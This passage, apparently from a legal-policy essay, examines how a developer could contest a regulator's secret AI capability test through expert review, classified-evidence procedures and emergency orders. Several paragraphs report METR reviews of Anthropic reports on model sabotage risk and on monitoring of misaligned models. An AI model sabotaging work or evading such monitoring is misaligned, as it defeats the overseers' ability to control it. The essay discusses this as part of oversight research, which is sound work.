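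White's argument about incentives is much weaker for an AI developer, which trains the model that takes the test and could benefit directly from knowing the questions. The case for an intermediary is therefore stronger than it was in 1979, but *Detroit Edison* doesn't establish a right to one. The company had volunteered to use a psychologist, and the Supreme Court decided only that the Board could not require more. At oral argument, the company's lawyer did accept that a "very suspect" test should go to a psychologist of the union's choice.

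The union also won a ruling on the cut-off score without seeing any of the questions. Using the company's own validation statistics, the arbitrator found that the cut-off of 10.3 was too high because it excluded some people who would probably have done the job well. He ordered a further evaluation of the three applicants who had scored between 9.3 and 10.3, and the company promoted one of them. A developer that disputes a regulator's threshold may likewise need good published statistics more than an expert with restricted access to the test. The expert is needed when the dispute is about particular items or grades.

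### Two different promises

An expert's promise not to reveal hazardous content protects the public but doesn't prevent contamination of the test. The expert could keep every question to herself and still advise the developer to buy more training data on failed cell cultures, or to make the model refuse questions about them. To prevent that, she must also stay out of the developer's training work until the regulator retires the test questions.

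Some experts need to make only one of these promises. An engineer who reviews harmless questions about DNA assembly must not work on training until the questions are retired, but could then discuss them with anyone. A university virologist with no AI clients may have no training work to give up, but must never publish a hazardous answer key.

Courts already use both kinds of restriction for trade secrets. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue a protective order under which a company reveals a secret only in a specified way, often to the other side's outside lawyers and independent experts. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that kept one company's in-house lawyer from seeing a competitor's secrets but let an independent consultant examine them. The lawyer advised his employer on matters where he could hardly have avoided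 using what he knew, even if he was honest.

The closest equivalent to a ban on training work is the "prosecution bar" in patent cases, which temporarily stops a lawyer who has seen a rival's technical secrets from drafting patent applications in the same field. In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that the information that triggers such a bar, the activities it forbids, its duration and its subject matter must reasonably reflect the risk. On that reasoning, an expert who has read the test's biology items should not help select biological training data or design refusals, but could work on the developer's speech recognition.

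The US government has protected its own tests this way. According to the Supreme Court, the Civil Service Commission had obtained protective orders that restricted copying of its tests and allowed only lawyers and professional psychologists to see them.

Psychologists' professional code also requires them to keep tests secure. The Sixth Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. The Detroit Edison Company*, an earlier ruling in the dispute, quotes a dissenting member of the labour board who pointed out that the union had no such obligation. AI evaluators have no licensing body that could strike them off, so a statute would have to supply the penalties. One model is the administrative protective order in trade law, which the US International Trade Commission uses in anti-dumping cases to let outside lawyers and consultants see rival companies' confidential data. The Commission can bar anyone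 who breaches the order, along with that person's partners and employer, from practising before it for up to seven years.

A court may even let the opposing lawyer see test materials if it can effectively punish misuse. In *Randy's Trucking v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court allowed a plaintiff's lawyer to receive psychological test materials under a protective order. It distinguished *Detroit Edison* partly because a judge could hold the lawyer in contempt for violating the order.

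Penalties do less to prevent accidental leaks than deliberate ones. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists precautions for outside evaluators who see a company's secrets, including on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened and access only to what the evaluator's role requires. The same precautions would protect a regulator's test when a developer's expert sees it. The expert could also do the regrading inside a secure enclave.

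For the invented case, the regulator could adopt these rules.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the expert? | The developer does, from anyone who passes vetting. The regulator can object for stated reasons, and an independent adjudicator decides. |
| What may the expert see? | All 200 items, the answer keys, the marking instructions, the prompts and the model's full answers, but only after the result. |
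| What may the expert tell the developer? | Item numbers, the kind of error in each and the corrected score. The regulator may remove hazardous details or clues to live items, but not conclusions. |
| What may the expert tell the adjudicator? | Everything, with the items attached. |
| What follows a breach? | Exclusion from future reviews, damages and, for deliberate disclosure of hazardous content, prosecution. If the developer used the leaked items, its result is void. |

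Under these rules, the developer might read that "the answer to item 117 omits a step that the key requires". It would have to trust its expert about the missing step, but it could decide whether to continue the challenge.

### Scores that nobody can check

A developer denied any such review could cite *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. The school district used software from a private company, SAS, to rate teachers by comparing their students' progress in standardised tests with the state average. It aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and did not show them even to the district, which didn't check the scores.

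Teachers facing dismissal could have a lawyer, cross-examine witnesses and address the school board, but they could not verify the score that had put their jobs at risk. The district conceded that they could not reproduce a score from the information it gave them. The teachers' expert also could not reproduce a score, although he had seen far more of the code than a teacher could. Small errors mattered because the difference between −1.99 and −2.01, though statistically meaningless, put a teacher in a different category.

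The district court relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). Two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the urine samples had been destroyed. They could question the laboratory's director about its general methods, but an appeals court held that due process entitled them to test the samples themselves. In a capability test, the record of items, prompts and answers is equivalent to the sample. A regulator that deleted this record would face the same due process problem as the aviation agency, even if it could explain its methods well.

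The Houston court held that if a public agency can't reconcile its use of a secret algorithm in a decision with due process, the remedy is to stop using the algorithm for that kind of decision. It did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. A regulator that licenses a test from a private organisation should therefore secure the right to show the test to experts before basing legal duties on it.

The court rejected the teachers' claim that the system was too vague. They knew they could lose their jobs over a low score and had a general idea of how the district measured them, and the court held that a sufficiently definite rule is not vague just because it is prone to error. A regulator that publishes an exact threshold and task description may likewise give fair notice and still violate due process by making the score impossible to check.

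The ruling has limited authority because a magistrate judge decided only that the due process claim could go to trial, and the parties then settled. According to the AFT, the Houston teachers' national union, the settlement prevents the district from using these scores to dismiss a teacher who cannot independently test or challenge them.

In the Houston system, each teacher's score depended on everyone else's, so verifying one score required the data for all of them, and correcting one meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district. A regulator would create the same difficulty in an AI test if it weighted items by how many other companies' models had passed them, because an expert checking one company's score would also need the other companies' results. A simple count of items passed out of 200 is cruder but much easier to check.

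### Reading the breath tester's source code

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* (2008) shows what can happen when experts do get access. Twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a machine that estimates blood alcohol from breath. The court appointed a judge to hear the evidence. Draeger, the machine's maker, refused to disclose the source code on any terms and declined the judge's invitation to join the case and negotiate a protective order. The judge decided that he could hold the refusal against the machine, but after four months of hearings without the code, he found the machine generally reliable.

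Draeger then joined the case, and the court sent the case back for a review of the code. To protect Draeger's secrets, the court wanted a single independent software company to review it, but the two sides could not agree on one, so each hired and paid its own. The two companies reached different conclusions, and it took another ten days of testimony to resolve the differences.

The review confirmed that the machine was generally reliable but exposed a programming error. When a driver's first two breath samples differed too much, the machine took a third and could then report the wrong final figure. The individual measurements were still correct and appeared on every printout, so the court could order the state to recalculate the results of all affected tests in pending cases instead of throwing them out. It also required the state to give public notice of future software changes.

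A regulator with a record of every answer could make the same kind of correction. If an expert proved that eight items had faulty answer keys, the regulator should rescore every model tested on those items, including models whose developers never complained. *Chun* also suggests that a statute should specify who decides when experts disagree. A jointly chosen expert would cost less than two rival experts, but a developer and a regulator in a dispute may be no better at agreeing on one than Draeger and the drivers were.

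### When a retest is enough

A regulator might prefer to offer a second test rather than open the first one to anyone, and could cite the Seventh Circuit's *Whitfield v. Illinois Board of Law Examiners* (1974). LeRoy Whitfield had failed the Illinois bar exam five times and wanted to compare his papers with model or successful answers. The court accepted that due process might entitle him to some protection, but thought that resitting the exam, which Illinois held twice a year, was an adequate way to expose grading errors. An examiner had also discussed his performance with him. The court thought that seeing the papers would achieve little unless the examiners also explained their grades, which they could not do for the several hundred people who failed each year. Access to the papers would also have disadvantaged people taking the exam for the first time.

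The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had decided *Banks*, took a similar view in *Brewer v. Wegmann*, relying on an earlier decision that an unqualified right to retake the exam serves the purpose of a hearing. The Seventh Circuit noted that the federal Administrative Procedure Act's rules for formal hearings do not apply to decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". An American regulator could argue that this exception covers a designation based only on a score, although it would not remove any constitutional right to a hearing.

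Whether a retest helps a developer depends on what went wrong the first time. If the model was unlucky in the items it was given, the obvious remedy is a fresh sample. If careless graders made the eight errors, new graders might not repeat them, but the result would still depend heavily on chance. A model with a true success rate of 19% would score 40 or more on a second test nearly two times in five. An expert who found the eight errors would have corrected the score without a retest.

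A retest does not help against a systematic fault. If faulty answer keys throughout the bank wrongly credited the model on 4% of items, they would add about eight successes to each test. The developer would probably get another score near 46, and the regulator would take it as confirmation of the first.

The regulator can stop a developer from retesting until it gets a lucky score by pooling the results of both tests, but any grading errors in the first test then count toward the pooled score. With 46 successes from the first test, the model would need only 34 in the next 200 items to stay at or above 20%. A model with a true success rate of 19% would get at least that many about four times in five.

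The practical reasons behind *Whitfield* are weaker here. Only a few companies build models near the threshold, so explaining the grades would not overwhelm the regulator. A model kept off the market for six months may be obsolete when it returns, whereas a bar candidate can do other work during that time. A retest seems a fair substitute for expert access if the developer's only complaint is bad luck and the duty is light or suspended until the retest. But if the developer has a specific reason to suspect the questions, the answer keys or the grading, it needs somebody to check them.

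### How restricted access works now

A study led by Microsoft produced a working system for sharing hazardous research. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI protein-design tools could rewrite the sequences of toxins so that the screening software used by DNA-synthesis companies often missed them. They did not publish their most sensitive data and code. Scientists who want them apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, and give their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and there are plans for declassifying it and for another organisation to take over if necessary.

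A regulator could use the existing scheme to vet people for hazard, but would have to add the ban on training work, because a legitimate biosecurity researcher at an AI company might qualify for the Microsoft data and still be the wrong person to read live test items.

In AI, most restricted access is in the other direction, with outside experts examining companies' secrets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has developed some useful practices for reporting on material that readers can't see. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published its reviews of two versions of the report, with an appendix on how they differed, and promised to update its review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinions.

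METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's account in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The report states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In the invented case, an expert could similarly tell the developer that nothing the regulator removed from the review affected the corrected score of 38.

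METR has still criticised developers that gave it access. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, although Anthropic had shared extra material in confidence. On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of a later Anthropic report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. After seeing examples missing from the public version, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

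Two companies have since made such access more permanent. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees, and compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

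The comparison with bank examiners only partly fits, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or negotiate the terms of their access. A developer challenging a secret test would be the one seeking access, and the regulator would control the vetting, the reading room and the redactions. The developer would need the protection that METR negotiated from Anthropic, under which the owner of the secrets can remove details from a report but cannot block it.

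### Capture, scarcity and cost

Experts who depend on one side for work may start to adopt its views. The campaign group Torchbearer Community argues that AI evaluators rely on companies for access, timing and the terms of confidentiality agreements, and that the two groups share staff and a culture. METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but they can't show what a more independent evaluator would have written. AVERI, the evaluator in Google's enclave trial, took no payment for that work and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

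A developer's expert in a legal dispute could face pressure from both sides, because the developer pays her and the regulator decides whether she passes vetting for the next case. If she embarrasses the regulator, it might delay her clearance. Having a separate body decide on clearance would help. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, want national authorities to certify or accredit outside evaluators. That would be a step toward this separation, provided that the accrediting authority didn't also run the test.

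Suitable experts are also scarce. A reviewer of hazardous biology items has to know the laboratory work, understand how testers prompt and grade models, pass vetting and give up training work for AI companies. Those companies are among the most likely employers of people with these skills. METR already appears on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them, and the same could happen with test items. Biologists could check the answers and AI specialists the prompts, so that no one needed both kinds of expertise. Shorter bans on training work would attract more people, but the regulator would then have to retire items sooner.

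Reviewers also need enough time. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. If an expert in the invented case spent half an hour on each of the 200 items, at an assumed $300 an hour, the review would take 100 hours and cost $30,000. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified used at least six engineers for each task, and a review with six experts per item would cost $180,000. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing could easily afford either sum, but a start-up might accept a doubtful designation rather than pay. White made the same prediction about unions in 1979.

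The regulator could refund the developer's costs when a review changes the result, but a small firm would still have to pay upfront. Public funding, or a levy on developers in proportion to their revenue, would address that. It would also be fairer, because a faulty answer key affects every model tested on that item. If the company that finds the fault has to pay for the whole review, each developer has a reason to wait for another to do it.

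## Hearing a challenge when the evidence is classified

A developer's expert can regrade a test only if the regulator lets the expert read it. If the test items are classified, the government may refuse, because it decides who gets a security clearance. The developer can still ask a court to set the decision aside, and the court must then decide how much of the evidence the developer needs to see for a fair hearing.

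### The Mathews factors

American courts approach that question through *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had reviewed George Eldridge's file and stopped his disability benefits without first giving him an oral hearing. The Supreme Court weighed the three factors that Mark and Scher apply to model approvals: the private interest, the risk of error and likely value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. Eldridge lost, partly because disability decisions usually depend on routine reports from medical specialists, which people can answer in writing.

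A regulator could say much the same about a capability score. But Eldridge's representative could read everything in the file, and the agency routinely sent a summary of the main evidence before it stopped payments. *Mathews* therefore supports holding a hearing on paper but offers little support for withholding the evidence from the person challenging the decision.

Judge Richard Posner treated the factors as a cost-benefit calculation in *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997), a case about parking fines. In the invented case, suppose a wrong designation costs the developer $50 million and a $30,000 expert review reduces the chance of one by ten percentage points. The review is then worth $5 million. The main drawback for the regulator is the risk of a leak. If a leak would do $1 billion of damage, the review is worthwhile as long as the expert has less than about a 0.5% chance of causing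 one. Nobody knows these figures, and judges tend to accept the government's estimate of the damage. But a regulator that refuses access should at least have to explain why the particular expert is too great a risk even after vetting.

### What the developer stands to lose

Courts weigh the factors only if the government has taken away a protected interest in liberty or property. A developer that already sells a model can probably show such an interest. Mark and Scher rely on *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after accidents unless they posted security for possible damages. The Supreme Court held that, before suspending a licence, the state had to hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. A court might likewise require a hearing before a developer loses a licence for its model.

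A developer would find it harder to establish an interest in an unreleased model. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would recognise an interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, although the money already spent on it could create an expectation. They suggest that licences should lapse unless renewed, so that no developer acquires an indefinite entitlement. The developer's claim depends heavily on how the legislature writes the law. Under the invented statute, a developer is free to release any model the statute doesn't cover, so a designation removes an existing freedom. Under an approval scheme, the developer would have to show that the law obliges the regulator to approve any model that meets the criteria.

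A company can also base its challenge on damage to its reputation. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, an official label that damages a company's reputation deprives it of liberty if the company also loses a legal right. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) applied this doctrine to Anthropic in August. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The designation labelled Anthropic an adversary and shut it out of defence contracts, so the court found a protected liberty interest without deciding whether Anthropic had also lost property.

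The label "covered frontier model" might not carry enough stigma to support this argument. Customers could take it as official confirmation that a model is unusually good. A finding that a model is dangerous would harm the developer's reputation more, particularly if it also disqualified the developer from government work.

### Ralls and the unclassified evidence

The nearest commercial precedent is the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near airspace the US Navy used for training. The committee, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had sent the committee its arguments without knowing what worried officials or what evidence they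 had. The court held that the order had taken the company's property without due process. Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to rebut it, but not to see the classified evidence.

In August 2026 the same court applied this rule to Hesai, a Chinese sensor manufacturer that the Defense Department had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The listing made Hesai ineligible for certain federal contracts and funding. Judge Garcia explained in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the department had to disclose its unclassified materials and let Hesai respond before finalising the decision. The department argued that any error was harmless because Hesai had not identified what evidence it would have submitted, but the court refused to assume that a response would have made no difference. That reasoning would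 help a developer, which can't say which grades are wrong until it has seen them.

However, a developer could prove a violation of due process and still have to keep its model off sale for months. The court left Hesai on the list while the department repeated the process, as the court had done in two earlier cases about terrorist designations.

A capability test question about routine DNA assembly may need to stay secret to prevent contamination, but an official can classify information only if its release could damage national security. Because such harmless items would be unclassified, a straightforward reading of *Ralls* would require the regulator to give the developer every one used in its test. The regulator would then have to retire them. It could instead ask a court to weigh contamination as a separate interest under *Mathews*, or offer the items only to an outside expert.

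If the government has classified the whole benchmark, a developer with a right to the unclassified evidence may receive little more than a letter stating the score. Courts have not settled whether that is enough. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit observed that none of its terrorist-designation cases had resolved whether a decision could depend critically on classified evidence the affected party never saw.

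### A judge reading alone

Suppose now that all 200 items in the invented case are classified and that, as before, eight of the 46 credited answers were incomplete. Governments can hold a hearing on classified evidence in several ways, which differ in whether anyone present could find the eight errors.

In the simplest procedure, the regulator gives the developer a redacted record and gives the judge the full one. The developer replies to what it can see. The judge then reads the rest in private, without the developer's lawyers, and decides whether it supports the regulator's decision.

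The D.C. Circuit approved this method in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004). The Federal Aviation Administration had revoked the American certificates of two Saudi pilots after another agency judged the men a security threat. The pilots could reply in writing, but they had not seen the specific evidence against them. The court read the classified record itself and ruled for the government. It assumed without deciding that the pilots, who lived abroad, had due process rights, but it gave little weight to their interest in using American certificates to fly foreign aircraft outside the United States. An American developer barred from its home market would have a much stronger interest.

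A judge could detect some scoring errors, such as a wrong total or an item that the selection program hadn't picked. But few judges could tell whether an answer about a failed cell culture omits an essential step. The judge could appoint a neutral scientist with a security clearance to regrade the answers, who would probably find at least some of the eight errors. Otherwise, the only specialists involved would be those who had already accepted the answers.

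Anthropic's California case illustrates the risk of having a judge review classified evidence alone. In its four-page justification memo, the department assumed that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted sworn evidence that it cannot access or change deployed models, and the government did not contest this. The Northern District of California concluded that Anthropic could readily have corrected the misunderstanding if the department had asked it first. If the memo had been classified and the judge had read it alone, she might have noticed that it cited no evidence for the claim, but she would have had no reliable way of knowing that the claim was wrong.

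### An unclassified substitute

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs American criminal trials that involve state secrets. It doesn't apply to a regulator's decision about an AI model, but a legislature could borrow its procedure.

1. The defendant tells the court what classified information the defence expects to reveal.
2. The judge decides in a closed hearing which of it is relevant and admissible.
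3. The government may offer a substitute, either a summary or a statement admitting the facts that the information would tend to prove.
4. The judge accepts the substitute only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence.
5. If no substitute is good enough and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charges or impose a lesser sanction, such as striking evidence or deciding an issue against the government.

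For a credited answer in the invented case, the substitute might read, "The answer key requires the worker to identify a contaminant, remove it and confirm its removal. The model did the first two." A biologist at the developer would notice the missing third step. But the regulator's staff write the substitute, and if they overlooked the missing step when they graded the answer, they will probably leave it out of the substitute too. The judge can compare the two documents but may not realise what is missing from both.

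The final step gives the government a strong reason to write a good substitute, but it could backfire in a capability test. If the regulator couldn't safely summarise 20 of the 46 successes and the judge struck those items, the score would fall to 26 out of 180, or 14.4%, and the model would go unregulated because its most dangerous answers no longer counted. A better sanction would be to have a neutral expert with security clearance regrade those items.

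### Security-cleared counsel

The court can instead let the developer's own lawyer see the evidence. The developer nominates a lawyer, and the government investigates the lawyer's background. The lawyer then reads the material in a secure room and uses it to argue the case in a closed hearing. The lawyer still works for the developer and can discuss everything with it except the classified material.

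In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury, which had frozen an Oregon charity's assets, should have tried to reduce the unfairness of using classified evidence, for instance by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the material. But the court found the error harmless, so the charity gained little from the ruling.

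A lawyer, like a judge, would need a scientist's help to find the eight errors. The scientist would also need clearance and would have to accept the ban on training work that applies to other experts. If both got access, they could check every answer for the developer. But the government can prevent this by refusing them clearance. The Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a security clearance, and courts seldom review refusals. An AI statute could help by requiring the government to keep a panel of cleared lawyers and scientists from which developers could choose.

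### The special advocate

Britain created special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised how the country decided to deport people on security grounds. A government law officer appoints a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, to represent the interests of someone who can't see the evidence. The advocate first reads the open material and may talk freely to that person until the government hands over the closed material. After that, the advocate needs the tribunal's permission to discuss the case with the person and must tell the government what they propose to say. In the closed hearings, the advocate argues for more disclosure, cross-examines the government's witnesses and challenges its evidence.

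Parliament extended closed hearings to ordinary civil cases in the Justice and Security Act 2013, so a dispute over a British capability test could involve a closed hearing.

In the invented case, the special advocate could point out that two graders had applied the same key differently, but would need a biologist with security clearance to find the eight incomplete answers. Special advocates have complained for years that they have no practical way to call their own experts. The advocate also couldn't show the answers to the developer's engineers, who know the model best and might recognise a suspiciously good answer as text copied from a published protocol.

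### How much the affected party must learn

In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreign nationals whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. The court held that a special advocate could make up for secret evidence only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. A man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place and time could offer an alibi without knowing who had reported him. Another detainee's open file showed large sums passing through his bank account, but the evidence linking the money to terrorism was secret, so the court found the procedure unfair to him.

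The House of Lords followed this ruling a few months later in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, a case about control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. The government could keep its sources and the details of its evidence secret. But if it disclosed only general assertions and the secret material was decisive, the hearing was unfair, however convincing that material seemed. The government therefore had to give the suspect a gist, a summary of the secret evidence detailed enough that the suspect could answer it. Lord Hoffmann thought the European court was wrong but considered himself bound to follow it.

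Both cases involved personal liberty. The Court of Appeal extended the requirement to a company in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2010), after the Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank. The Treasury had to give the bank enough information to refute the main allegations as far as possible, not merely deny them. The UK Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), deciding that an immigration officer suing for discrimination after losing his security clearance had no automatic right to a gist. An order stopping a developer from selling its model looks more like the restrictions on Bank Mellat than Tariq's case, but a duty only to file reports might not.

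The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes the grounds of a decision from the evidence for it. In *ZZ* (2013), British officials had refused to let a man with French and Algerian nationality return to the United Kingdom. The court held that officials could withhold evidence where state security strictly required it, but had to tell him at least the essence of the grounds. For a capability test, a regulator might meet this requirement by giving the developer the score, the threshold and the type of tasks. The developer would then know why the regulator had acted, but couldn't check whether the grading was correct.

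*Kadi II* (2013) partly fills that gap by requiring judges to examine the evidence. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the United Nations had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The Court of Justice held that at least one of the stated reasons needed adequate factual support. It found most of the allegations specific enough for Kadi to answer, but the EU authorities had given the judges no evidence for them, so he won. If a regulator refused to show EU judges the graded answers, the judges would have to decide without that evidence, and a bare score might not be enough. Judges who did receive the answers would still find it hard to grade biology.

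The Ninth Circuit allowed more secrecy in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019). The government had given American citizens on the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding aircraft, unclassified statements of some of its reasons for listing them. It withheld other reasons and much of the evidence. The court acknowledged the risk of error but decided that the interest in preventing terrorism justified the secrecy. Under *A v United Kingdom*, the government would have lost if the undisclosed reasons were decisive and the disclosed ones were too general to answer.

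*Kashem* would help an American regulator that disclosed part of its case, but it fits a capability test imperfectly. A qualified reader can check a test score because it records what a model did on particular tasks, while the No Fly List depends on predictions about what people will do, which are hard to check. Further disclosure therefore has a greater expected benefit than in *Kashem*, and that benefit is the second *Mathews* factor.

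### A gist of the test result

A person accused of attending a training camp knows where they were on the day, but a developer wasn't present at a secret test and doesn't know what its model wrote. It could therefore say almost nothing in response if told only that "the model scored 23% on classified biology tasks." The gist has to give the developer the kind of facts about the test that a human suspect would already know about their own actions.

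In the invented case, where the best estimate decides and 40 successes are enough for coverage, part of an adequate gist might read:

> The model succeeded on 46 of 200 items: 10 of 80 troubleshooting tasks, 12 of 60 experimental-design tasks and 24 of 60 data-analysis tasks. It had one attempt at each, with the published tools. It refused 14 items. Testers repeated these on the version without refusal training, which succeeded on five. Both graders accepted all 46 answers. Nine of them (items 12, 31 and 58 to 64) omitted a quantity that a laboratory worker would need. The graders treated the omission as minor because a competent worker could find the quantity in a standard manual.

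The developer could now submit evidence that workers who lack the quantity usually fail, or that standard manuals disagree about it. If the tribunal rejected all nine answers, the score would drop to 37 out of 200, or 18.5%, and the model would fall outside the statute. The developer could also run its own data-analysis tasks and ask why it got 25% where the regulator got 40%.

The regulator should add the version of the item bank, the graders' error rate and any items it discarded. For hazardous items, it could describe in general terms what the answer key required, as in the contaminant example. It need not disclose the biological agent, the missing quantity or the wording of the question.

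Even with this gist, the developer can dispute only the reasoning that the graders recorded. Like any summary, it would not reveal the eight undeserved successes if both graders had overlooked them. A fair procedure therefore needs both a gist and a cleared expert, unless the designation has only minor consequences.

### When the government says it cannot wait

The government's best reply is that a hearing could cause the harm the government wants to prevent. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on Friday, and on Tuesday the regulator finds that the model can help someone make a weapon. If the regulator gives notice and waits for a response, the developer may publish early, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Disclosing an unclassified summary of the evidence is also risky, because if it lists the tasks on which the model did best, a thief could learn what the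 model would be useful for.

Courts accept this reasoning in emergencies. Mark and Scher cite cases in which officials seized diseased food before a hearing, and they expect courts to let regulators withdraw a model in similar circumstances. In *Hesai*, Garcia discusses a case in which officials seized a yacht without warning because the owner could have moved or hidden it. But the government needs a specific reason for withholding notice. The Defense Department argued that advance notice would let companies conceal their ties to foreign governments, and the court rejected this because the department had not explained how a publicly traded company that was already on the list would do so. A regulator would have a much better argument if a developer were about to publish a model's weights. If the developer offers the model only through its own servers, the regulator can usually give notice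 first, because it can still have access switched off later.

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court let the state suspend him before a full hearing because the expert's test gave it probable cause. But the state had set no deadline for the later hearing and allowed itself 30 days afterwards to decide, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on his challenge. The Court held that this violated due process. By the same reasoning, a regulator could act on a failed capability test immediately, provided the developer could challenge it before the order had caused most of its harm.

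The September 2026 ruling on Anthropic's other supply-chain designation is also about timing. The Department of War had excluded Claude from its supply chain under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which normally requires notice and a chance to respond first. The statute allows a temporary delay when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but the department must then give notice as soon as practicable. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then gave the company a fair opportunity to contest it.

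That holding supports acting first and hearing the company afterwards. It gives little help to a regulator that wants to conceal its reasons, because the court relied on Anthropic having received them. It also doesn't settle what the government must do with evidence it refuses to disclose. The California court had reached the opposite result a month earlier, but it was reviewing a different designation under a different statute, and it found no urgency. The department had also filed its entire record publicly in that case, so it could hardly argue that secrecy had prevented it from giving notice.

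Even an expedited challenge can be slow. Anthropic received notice on March 4 and the written determination on March 19, according to its brief (2026). On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the Department of War on April 17 to rescind the designation. The department reaffirmed it on June 3, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

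Anthropic argued that the June decision could not make up for the lack of a hearing beforehand (MLex, *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process*). The court ruled against Anthropic 205 days after the first notice. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse expects the full court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

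A developer whose model became obsolete in those seven months would gain little from winning. An AI statute should therefore set its own deadlines for emergency orders. It could require the official to state in writing why notice can't wait, give the developer a gist within three days and a hearing before an independent tribunal within 14, and end the order after 21 days unless the tribunal confirms it. The order should also restrict no more than the emergency requires. For example, it might bar a developer from publishing its weights but let existing customers keep their access through its servers. That would keep the weights private while the tribunal decided, and the developer would lose three weeks if the regulator turned out to be wrong.

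## What AI laws publish, withhold and let developers contest

No American state has had to set deadlines like these, because none yet makes legal duties depend on a secret capability test. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and in all three, published numbers determine who is covered. A "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

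These state laws mostly protect developers' secrets from public disclosure. In a secret government-run test, the regulator withholds information from the developer, so a legislature designing one can copy only part of what the states have done. The European Union's AI Act is a closer match because it lets the European Commission test a model itself.

### Four laws compared

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the first state law to require outside audits of frontier AI.

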